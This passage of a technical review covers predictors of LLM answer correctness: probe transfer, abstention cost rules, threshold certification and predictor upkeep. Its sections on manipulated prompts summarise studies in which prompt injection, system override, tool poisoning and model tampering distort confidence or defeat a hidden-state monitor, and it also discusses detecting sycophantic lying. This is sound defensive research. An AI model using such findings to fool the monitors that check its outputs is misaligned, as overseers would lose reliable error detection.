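*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* considers three explanations for poor transfer. Correctness labels may correlate with surface features such as answer length, the probes may be too simple, or the hidden states may contain no general signal of correctness.

To test the first explanation, the study used the labelling method described earlier, which adds "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe has to predict whether the added word fits:

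| Answer | Added word | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 1 |
| Right | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

The four classes are equally common, so neither the answer's length nor the added word predicts the target by itself. A user can score a new answer by adding "True" and taking the predicted probability that the word fits.

The study trained four-class probes, which are small neural networks, on TriviaQA and tested them without retraining on two other sets of factual questions. The table gives their AUROC, then that of ordinary probes trained on right-or-wrong labels.

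| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The four-class probes did better in five of the six tests on new datasets. For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes did better than the four-class probes on TriviaQA but worse on the other datasets, as expected if they had relied on shortcuts. Qwen's results don't fit this explanation, because its ordinary probe was already much worse on TriviaQA, where shortcuts should have helped.

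The two kinds of probe also used hidden states from different tokens, with the ordinary probes using the end of the answer and the four-class probes using the added word. On hidden states from the end of the answer, the four-class networks had an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.70 for Gemma and no better than chance for the other two models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better token position rather than better labels.

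A neural network may also get around the balancing by combining a feature such as answer length with the added word. If 80% of short answers are right, "True" fits 80% of them and "False" fits 20%, so length and the added word together predict the target. The study acknowledges that its networks may do something of this kind, so its results don't rule out a shortcut that happens to work on all three datasets.

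Performance on the training dataset was a poor guide to which probe would transfer. For Qwen, a linear probe based on the difference between class averages reached only 0.54 on TriviaQA validation questions but 0.67 on PopQA, ahead of the network's 0.57. For Gemma, the network kept 95% of its above-chance performance on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA when its input was limited to the 64 directions in which hidden states vary most.

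### New benchmarks and programming languages

The same coding problem can be solved in several languages, so researchers can change the language while keeping the problem fixed. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs and then answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. The researchers tried to predict whether the program passed its tests and whether the model's verdict on it was right. These outcomes can differ because a model can correctly reject a faulty program.

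They compared six predictors:

- Output confidence is the probability of "Yes" when predicting whether the program is right, and the probability of the chosen verdict when predicting whether the verdict is right.
- EigenScore measures how far apart the hidden states of several sampled programs are.
- The ordinary probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state just before the verdict.
- LAT finds the main direction of difference between passing and failing programs.
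- Counterfactual simulation and the value probe use only the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict.

To find that part, Campos and colleagues copied pieces of one hidden state into another. Let h_b be the hidden state for one program (the base) and h_s the hidden state for another (the source). The columns of a matrix R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span a small subspace. The altered state is

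h′ = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b)

If the hidden state had three numbers and the subspace were the first, a base of (2, 5, 1) and a source of (−3, 4, 0) would give (−3, 5, 1). The model then continues its computation from h′. Training adjusts R until the base program gets the source program's verdict, while the rest of the base's hidden state stays unchanged. Campos and colleagues used a six-dimensional subspace.

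Counterfactual simulation copies a program's values into 16 other programs and measures how consistently this gives them the same verdict. The value probe learns to distinguish "Yes" from "No" from the six numbers, without any copying. It uses a clear result either way as a sign that the verdict is right.

The table gives AUROC for predicting whether the verdict is right. The language columns average over Python, C++ and Java. The last two columns cover shifts between LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (tasks that use software libraries).

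| Model and predictor | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder: confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-Coder: ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-Coder: counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-Coder: value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
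| gpt-oss: confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
| gpt-oss: ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss: counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.556 |
| gpt-oss: value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe still beat output confidence by 0.09 in a new language. It also beat the best method that doesn't use the subspace by 0.04 on average, a difference too large to be chance. Random six-dimensional subspaces reached only 0.48 to 0.61, so the small number of dimensions doesn't explain the result.

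The value probe did not have this advantage on gpt-oss, where it did worse than the ordinary probe in a new language. In some of gpt-oss's layers, copying the subspace produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but a value probe's accuracy in those layers was close to chance. So part of the hidden state can control the model's verdict without indicating whether that verdict is correct.

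Changing the benchmark lowered the predictors' performance more than changing the language did. All three predictors trained on LiveCodeBench for Qwen3-Coder fell below 0.5 on BigCodeBench, so output confidence would have worked better.

Predictors of whether the program itself was correct transferred better between benchmarks. Those trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.58 to 0.66 on BigCodeBench, close to the 0.59 to 0.69 of predictors trained on BigCodeBench itself, largely because they recognised problems that the model tends to fail. In a new language, the ordinary probe's score fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss. Output confidence barely changed, at about 0.76 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.69 for gpt-oss, so the probe lost its whole advantage on gpt-oss. EigenScore, which needs no labels, was near chance (0.504) for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench.

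### Negation, layers and post-training

Simple true-or-false statements show more clearly why transfer fails. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a linear probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified new statements of the same form almost perfectly.

On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe would do this if it detected whether the city and country belong together. Paris and Australia don't, so such a probe would rate the negated statement false, although it is true. Probes from middle layers worked well on both the original and negated statements. Someone who chose the layer using only the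 original statements could easily have picked one where the probe had learned something other than truth.

Probes also failed on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements that exactly two cities in a list were in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the hidden states contained a usable signal for the harder task, but in a different direction. Putting a question such as "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the probes' directions and lowered the performance of existing probes at some layers.

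Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, can make one kind of falsehood harder to detect with probes trained on other kinds. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of statement, such as definitions, facts about the world and facts about fiction. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, it was 0.59 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger one. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes for each version, so we can't tell from this result whether an existing probe would still work after its model is updated.

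They could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) from its similarity to a probe trained on the new kind of statement. If a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data, the similarity is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The similarity between the two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data. A probe is expected to do well when its scores closely match those of a probe that already works. Calculating the similarity requires labels for the new kind of statement, so it can explain a failure but can't predict one.

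Most of these probes scored statements in the model's input rather than answers it had generated. A failure predictor may also have to detect errors that the model cannot recognise as false, so it could transfer less well.

### When retraining the probe is not enough

In all of these cases, a probe trained on the new data might have worked. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether some of the signal itself disappears. They added typos to true and false statements, translated them or changed the word order, and trained new probes on the altered versions. For Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements, linear probes, small neural networks and P(True) all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original wording. All three got worse as the model assigned the wording lower probability, P(True) fastest. Retraining a probe can't recover information that the hidden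 states no longer contain in a usable form.

### Training on more kinds of data

A predictor that depends too much on one dataset can be trained on several. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu, Chen and colleagues in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. Ying and colleagues found that a single linear probe trained on all their kinds of statement and lying did well on every one. Since that training included sycophantic lying, the result shows that one direction can cover known cases but doesn't show whether it would cover a new one.

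Tests on tasks left out of training are more informative, but their results conflict. Broader training helped Kadavath and colleagues' predictor on GSM8K. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained detectors on nine datasets and tested them on a tenth, where on average the detectors did worse than a plain log-probability score. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, which may partly explain their better result. Training on more datasets also helps less if none of them resembles the new task, as with HotpotQA in Kamath and colleagues' experiments.

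Another approach is to add training examples that break a known shortcut. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) markedly improved a lie-detection probe by moving it from the last token of the statement to the token that ends the speaker's turn, even with the same training data. Formatting the data as a chat helped further, and adding questions designed to separate lying from patterns that usually accompany it gave the most robust probe. Both position and training data mattered, which supports caution about the four-class result. Adding examples to break a shortcut also requires someone to identify it first.

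A few hundred labelled answers from the new task, if available, are more dependable than any of these remedies. They show whether the predictor still ranks answers correctly and whether output confidence would do better. If there are enough to train on, they may be better used to train the main model than the predictor. When Kamath and colleagues had examples from the new dataset, training BERT on them and using its softmax confidence gave a lower AURC than training the separate predictor on them.

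### Manipulated prompts and output-side scores

Ordinary distribution shift is accidental, but an attacker can search for inputs that distort a system's confidence so that it accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

Manipulated prompts can distort a model's stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested this in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, a peer-reviewed NeurIPS paper, mainly using Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on medical questions, common misconceptions and questions that require several steps of reasoning. Altered prompts lowered average stated confidence by up to 30%, even when their meaning stayed much the same. They also changed many answers, including, in the worst case, every answer that had been right. Most of the common defences didn't help or made things worse. The alterations were designed to lower confidence, so the direct danger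 is that a system withholds good answers or sends too many of them to people for checking. These models are old, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question and found that models often became consistently wrong when the prompt contained misleading information. A system that trusts agreement between samples would accept those answers, which is more harmful than rejecting correct ones.

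Token probabilities can be distorted too, at least by someone who can tamper with the model. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) showed that such a person can make a model appear much less certain on chosen inputs without changing its answer. Controlling the model is a much stronger requirement than controlling the prompt, but the attack matters to anyone who downloads a model from an unknown source.

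### Manipulated prompts and probes

Once trained, a probe reads a model's hidden states and not its stated confidence, so it may survive manipulation that ruins stated confidence. In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025), misleading prompts made a model give wrong final answers even though its reasoning was mostly right. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states lost only a little accuracy, while the same kind of prompt pushed the model's stated confidence to zero for every statement. The classifier learns from stated confidence instead of correctness labels, so manipulation during training would have ruined it too.

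Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, found a case where a probe did much worse than output-side scores. They studied models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, for example to handle bank accounts or book travel. They trained probes on normal use to predict whether the next call would be wrong, then tested them in normal use and under three kinds of manipulation, including prompt injection, in which the data a model processes contain hostile instructions. The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-14B.

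| Condition | Probe | Token entropy | Log-probability | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.677 |
| Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
| System override | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.730 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.673 |

Under system override, the probe rated wrong calls as safer than right ones slightly more often than not, while the three output-side scores worked as well as before. Most of the other results are inconclusive, since only six of Bhandari and Lingthep's 72 comparisons across three models showed statistically significant differences in their main test, all for this model and condition. For Qwen2.5-7B, token entropy already predicted failures much better than the probe in normal use (0.799 against 0.621), so manipulation can't be the main reason for the probe's weakness.

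The probes were also at a disadvantage because they used the last layer's hidden state from before the model wrote its call, whereas entropy and log-probability came from the call itself. They were trained on only about 1,000 examples across all three models, and most predictions came from a separate probe for each step of a task. A probe on a middle layer at the end of the call might have held up better.

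The manipulation in these tests was meant to change what the model did, not to fool the predictor. Entropy and log-probability stayed stable, and the hidden-state classifier still worked under misleading prompts, but this is weak evidence that any of them would still work if someone tried to distort them.

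## When should a system answer, abstain or escalate, and at what cost?

A system can use a failure predictor's score to decide whether to return an answer, withhold it, or escalate to a stronger model or a person. The best choice depends on how much harm errors do and how much reviews cost, so two organisations could sensibly use the same predictor with different thresholds.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, E the cost of giving a wrong answer, and A the cost of abstaining. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, so it is cheaper than abstaining when

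(1 − p) × E < A, or p > 1 − A / E

If an error costs 10 and human review costs 2, the system should answer when its chance of being right is above .8. At .9, the expected cost of answering is 1, less than the cost of review. At .7, the expected cost is 3, so review costs less.

This rule goes back to Chow's work on abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability often doesn't matter. With a threshold of .8, for example, the decision is the same whether the probability is .88 or .96.

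Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get 5% of the escalated answers wrong, abstaining costs 2 + .05 × 10 = 2.5, and the threshold falls to .75.

A single confident error can cancel the savings from reviewing only some answers. In the first section's example, three of the ten answers are wrong. Answering everything costs 30, or 10 per error, and reviewing everything costs 20, or 2 per answer. With the threshold at .8, the system answers five questions, including one it gets wrong with a score of .93, and sends the other five to review. The error costs 10 and the reviews cost 10, so the total is 20, the same as reviewing everything. If the error had scored .30, it would have gone to review too, and the total would have been 12.

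### When the scores must be calibrated

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with the exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Suppose an error costs 10 and a review costs 2, and a predictor gives 100 answers a score of .9, but only 70 are right. The rule accepts all 100, and the 30 errors cost 300, while reviewing every answer would have cost 200. To apply the rule at these costs, an operator needs to know which score corresponds to an actual accuracy of 80%.

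Filling a fixed review quota requires only a good ranking. If people can check 200 of every 1,000 answers, the system sends them the 200 with the lowest scores, whatever those scores are.

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, turn the cost rule into a measure called EURO. For a threshold τ,

EURO = [(1 − τ) × right answers accepted + τ × wrong answers withheld] / [(1 − τ) × all right answers + τ × all wrong answers]

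A perfect predictor scores 1 at every threshold. Averaging the score over all thresholds gives a single number for comparing predictors. If a model is right half the time, a predictor that always outputs 0.5 has an average EURO of 0.75, so 0.75 is a poor result on such a task.

ACUTE trains a random forest on a model's hidden states and the probability of its answer. One version averages the hidden states over the answer and compresses each layer to 20 numbers. The table gives this version's average EURO over six open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-14B. The recalibrated score uses only the answer's probability, adjusted on labelled examples.

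| Task | Answer probability | Recalibrated probability | ACUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Recalibration alone brought most of the improvement, and adding hidden states helped much only for tool calls. On that task, with Gemma 3 12B, ACUTE trained on 25 labelled examples did better than recalibration trained on 1,000. The baselines did not include P(True) or repeated sampling, which might have narrowed the gap.

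### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

An organisation may not know its costs but may have a limit on the error rate, such as 10% of the answers it gives. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe how to choose a threshold for such a limit:

1. Score a set of labelled answers that played no part in training the predictor.
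2. For each candidate threshold, count the n answers it accepts and the k errors among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, because k/n may be low by luck.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the limit, choose the one that accepts the most answers.

Let δ be the chance one is willing to take that the bound is too low. The Hoeffding bound is

k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

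The Clopper–Pearson bound is usually tighter. It is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would occur with probability δ.

Suppose a threshold accepts 200 labeled answers, 10 of them wrong. With δ at 5%, the upper bound on the error rate is 13.7% using Hoeffding and 8.3% using Clopper–Pearson, so only the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies the threshold for a 10% limit. Even with no errors among the accepted answers, certifying a 5% limit takes 59 labeled answers, and a 1% limit takes 299.

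Dong and Shinnou tested both bounds on seven open-weight models, using semantic entropy as the score. Llama-3.1-8B got 11.5% of TriviaQA questions wrong by their labels. With a 5% limit on the error rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound let it answer 72% of the questions, with an average error rate of 4.2%. With the Hoeffding bound, no threshold was acceptable in 52 of 100 random splits of the data.

### Trying many thresholds

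These bounds hold for one threshold chosen in advance. Trying 20 thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will look safe by chance. The Bonferroni correction replaces δ with δ/K for K thresholds, so here each test uses 0.25% instead of 5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound in the example then rises from 8.3% to about 11%, and the threshold no longer passes.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes how to avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one part of the data and certifying it on another, so that only one threshold is tested on the second part.

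In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) instead tests thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it tests passes, which has a probability of at most δ.

This argument holds only if testing stops at the first failure. Dong and Shinnou also skip the correction in their experiments, citing this kind of sequential test. But their published algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the loosest threshold that passes, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Their average error rates were nearly always within the limit, but individual splits may have exceeded it.

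Loosening the threshold can raise or lower the error rate among accepted answers, because the next answer accepted may be wrong or right. An earlier method takes the loosest threshold that meets the error limit on the calibration data, with a small allowance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which this method's true error rate exceeds the limit.

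One proposed method starts from a strict threshold that other data have shown to be safe, then searches only slightly looser ones. Suppose the starting threshold answers 40% of questions with a 5% error rate, and the limit is 10%. With 1,000 calibration answers, the method's formula lets the search go at most 20 answers further, so coverage can rise to about 42%.

Their guarantee covers the error rate averaged over possible calibration sets. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains that, under such a guarantee, a threshold chosen from one particular calibration set can still produce an error rate above the limit.

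### How much abstention a limit requires

Even a perfect predictor may have to withhold many answers. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the limit is α. If the system answers a share c, its answers can contain errors on at most αc of all questions. At best, everything it withholds is wrong, which accounts for another 1 − c. Therefore

μ ≤ αc + (1 − c), so the share withheld is at least (μ − α) / (1 − α)

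Kotte applied this formula to open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On a task of finding names in news text, the largest model had an error score of 24%, so keeping errors to 10% would require withholding at least 15.6% of its outputs. The smallest model, with an error score of 42%, would have to withhold at least 35.6%. On open-ended trivia questions from NQ-Open, where errors averaged 80%, the minimum was 78%. A real predictor would have to withhold more than these minimums, so μ is worth estimating before building one.

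### When the data change

All of these guarantees assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the calibration data. In 16 tests, Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and used it on another where the model's overall error rate was above the limit. In 14 of the tests, the error rate among the answers given was still above the limit. Updating the threshold after each graded answer did not reduce that number.

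*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* bounds how much its average guarantee weakens when the data change. If the change raises the frequency of accepted errors by at most d at any threshold, the guaranteed limit rises from α to α + d. But an operator usually can't tell how large d is without labels from the new data.

A well-chosen score can make violations rarer. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3 models choose among fixed options, then changed the subject, the mix of classes or the list of options. They compared softmax confidence with a learned score that also used entropy, the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options. Both scores had a certified 10% limit.

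| Model | Tests over the limit, softmax | Tests over the limit, learned score | Coverage, softmax | Coverage, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 | 43% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 | 56% | 56% |

The learned score ranked errors no better than softmax confidence. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the same softmax threshold means different things with 4 options than with 77, and that the learned score adjusts for this. But no threshold could make Qwen3-0.6B reliable on bank-customer requests or financial tweets, where 30% to 60% of its decisions were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident in.

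A guarantee can also fail when the questions are familiar but the mix of easy and hard ones changes. Salem and colleagues found that a single threshold then exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials. They propose a separate threshold for each group, with δ divided among the groups. On ARC-Challenge, with no change in the mix, this reduced violations for Qwen3-4B from 11% of 500 trials to none, but it also reduced coverage from 85% to 48%.

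The 11% is above the 5% that the single threshold was supposed to allow. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set. Another likely cause is that they took the loosest of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried. Chance variation in the test sets would also add some violations.

### Few errors, many false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and falsely flags 10% of right answers. If 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged answers, about 30%, are wrong.

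With the earlier costs, reviewing a flagged answer costs 2 and is still worthwhile if the answer has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. In the next table, we assume that reviewers correct every error they see.

| Errors per 1,000 answers | Flags | Real errors among them | Cost without checks | Cost with flags reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 240 | 160 (67%) | 2,000 | 880 |
| 50 | 135 | 40 (30%) | 500 | 370 |
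| 10 | 107 | 8 (7%) | 100 | 234 |

When the model's error rate is below about 3%, reviewing the detector's flags costs more than it saves. A detector that saves money today may therefore lose money when a better model replaces the current one, unless the operator raises the threshold for flagging an answer.

### What each check needs

The main options differ in how much access to the model they require and how much work they add.

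| Check | Access to the answering model | Labels | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | To set the threshold | Almost none |
| Probe | Hidden states | To train it and set the threshold | A very small classifier |
| Confidence head | Hidden states or attention weights | Usually thousands | A larger network, such as Gnosis at about 25 milliseconds |
| Repeated sampling | Text | To set the threshold | Several full answers |
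| Judging model | Text | To set the threshold | At least one pass over the answer |
| Human review | Text | None | A person's time |

Subramani and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B took 15.75 seconds to generate a tool call and the ACUTE classifier took 0.00007 seconds to run on it, so the classifier's running time is negligible. It takes more effort to label the classifier's training data and write software that saves the hidden states.

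Users of a closed model can't apply the methods in the table that need hidden states, and some providers don't release token probabilities either. Users can still sample repeatedly, prompt the model for a stated confidence, or use a second model, such as the shared predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained.

### A cheap check followed by an expensive one

A cascade runs a cheap check on every answer and an expensive one only where the result is likely to change the decision. Suppose a judging model costs 0.1 per answer, catches 80% of errors and falsely flags 10% of right answers. People review whatever it flags. If an answer has a chance e of being wrong, asking the judge first has an expected cost of

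0.1 + 2 × [.8e + .1(1 − e)] + 10 × .2e = 0.3 + 3.4e

The terms are the judge's fee, the reviews and the errors it misses.

| Predictor's score | Answer at once | Ask the judge first | Send straight to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| .99 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2 |
| .80 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 2 |
| .30 | 7.00 | 2.68 | 2 |

The judge is the cheapest choice for scores between .50 and about .95. The system should answer directly when the score is higher and go straight to human review when it is lower.

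This calculation assumes that the judge catches the same share of errors at every predictor score. The judge is less useful if it misses the same errors as the predictor. Saeed and colleagues cite a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that small decision models and larger judging models tend to err on the same items. If the judge caught only 40% of errors, the range where it is worth using would shrink to between .74 and .91. An operator should therefore measure the judge's catch rate on the answers that the predictor would pass on to it.

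### Skipping the reasoning

A probe can also save computation by predicting what the model will do. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict the answer the model would give after writing out its reasoning. If a probe was confident enough, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the reasoning.

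On 27 text-classification datasets, this reduced inference cost by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. When a dataset was left out of training, the average saving rose to 81% and the average accuracy loss to 2.3 points.

Such a probe can be right even when the model's answer is wrong. Other probes in the study predicted whether the model would decline to answer. They made confident predictions for 15% to 83% of the prompts, depending on the dataset, and were right more than 90% of the time. Some could predict whether the model would fail to follow the requested output format. The probes failed to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, and they were less accurate when the model wrote a long output.

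Ashok and May aimed for 90% agreement with the model's eventual behaviour, but agreement fell to 84% on one formatting task. They chose the lowest threshold that reached 90% on validation data, without an upper bound on the error rate, so some shortfall was to be expected.

### Giving up partway through

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, apply the cost rule at every token of the answer, not just at the end of the prompt. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining r. With V_t for the chance that the current attempt will end in a right answer, the system stops when

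V_t < r

A small neural network estimates V_t from the last layer's hidden states. Every position in a training solution gets the same label, correct or incorrect, based on the final answer.

The tests used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3-mini. The system abstained on 90% of the competition problems, and the table gives its accuracy on the rest. The baselines decided whether to abstain either before the solution began or after its first 100 tokens.

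| Model | Accuracy on all problems | Best baseline | Stopping at any token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

At this very high abstention rate, Phi-3-mini would answer ten out of 100 problems and get about six right, losing about ten of the 16 it could have solved. On the easier GSM8K problems, abstaining on 10% raised accuracy from 87–88% to 92%.

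Deciding to abstain partway through a solution saves fewer tokens than deciding before it starts. The method kept 63% to 86% of the savings at a 10% abstention rate, and 92% to 95% at a 90% rate. Davidov and colleagues did not compare it with a probe on finished solutions, so the results don't show how much accuracy early stopping loses. Stopping at the first low score can also end an attempt that would have recovered.

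The difference between ranking and calibration matters here too. To abstain on a fixed share of problems, a user can set the threshold from the distribution of scores on held-out problems. With thresholds set this way, the actual abstention rate was within 1.2 points of the intended rate on average. Setting r to the real value of a fallback requires calibrated estimates of V_t, and Davidov and colleagues report that theirs could be better calibrated.

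### Training the model to abstain

Instead of adding a predictor, developers can train the model itself to say "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues compared this with selective answering in October 2026. They break the error rate among answered questions into parts:

error rate = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate and c is coverage. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

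Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong. The system withholds 20 answers, 12 of them wrong, which leaves 18 errors among 80 answers, an error rate of 22.5%. If training also corrects a net four of the remaining answers, the error rate falls to 17.5%. This further drop comes from better answers, with no improvement in choosing when to abstain.

TruthRL is a reinforcement-learning method that rewards right answers with 1, abstentions with 0 and wrong answers with −1. Its advantage came largely from better answers rather than from better choices about when to abstain. Of the questions TruthRL abstained on, the original model had got 84.3% wrong. When semantic entropy was used to decide which questions the original model should abstain on, the figure was 84.6% at the same coverage.

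Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and then added a separate confidence score. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of factual questions. Each row of the table gives average error rates at the same coverage as the abstention-trained model. Both selective methods use a probe.

| Abstention training | Its error rate | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
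|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (learns from examples of "I don't know") | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO (reinforcement learning with changing rewards) | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Accuracy training plus a probe was compared with three versions of TruthRL that had different rewards for abstaining. It had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. That advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was 0.3 points lower on average.

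The clearer advantage of a separate score is that users can change coverage by moving a threshold. An abstention-trained model has a built-in answer rate, and even retraining TruthRL with different rewards moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

### Keeping the predictor up to date

Changing the answering model can invalidate both the predictor and its threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training Llama-3.1-8B for accuracy often made its token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at ranking answers. Probes held up better, but the researchers had refitted them to each new version of the model. After updating a model, an operator should therefore collect new answers and labels, refit the probe and certify the threshold again.

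Recertification doesn't guarantee that errors will stay within the limit. Saeed and colleagues updated their models on a series of new tasks and certified new thresholds with a 10% error limit. In one run on the original tasks, Qwen3-4B answered 86% of questions with 4.7% errors, while Qwen3-0.6B answered 65% with 11.6% errors. Their procedure allowed a 10% chance of certifying an unsafe threshold, and even a safe threshold can exceed the limit by chance on a finite test set.

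Input length may change even when the model doesn't. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. Those probes detect harmful requests, but the same problem could affect correctness probes, particularly those that average over many tokens. Test data should therefore include inputs as long as those users send.

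Reviewing only the withheld answers doesn't show how many of the released ones are wrong, so an operator also needs labels for a random sample of released answers. If 2 of 100 sampled answers are wrong, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is about 6.2%. Repeating this check every week makes a misleadingly good result more likely, just as trying many thresholds does. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) provides a bound for randomly sampled labels that stays valid however often the operator checks the results.
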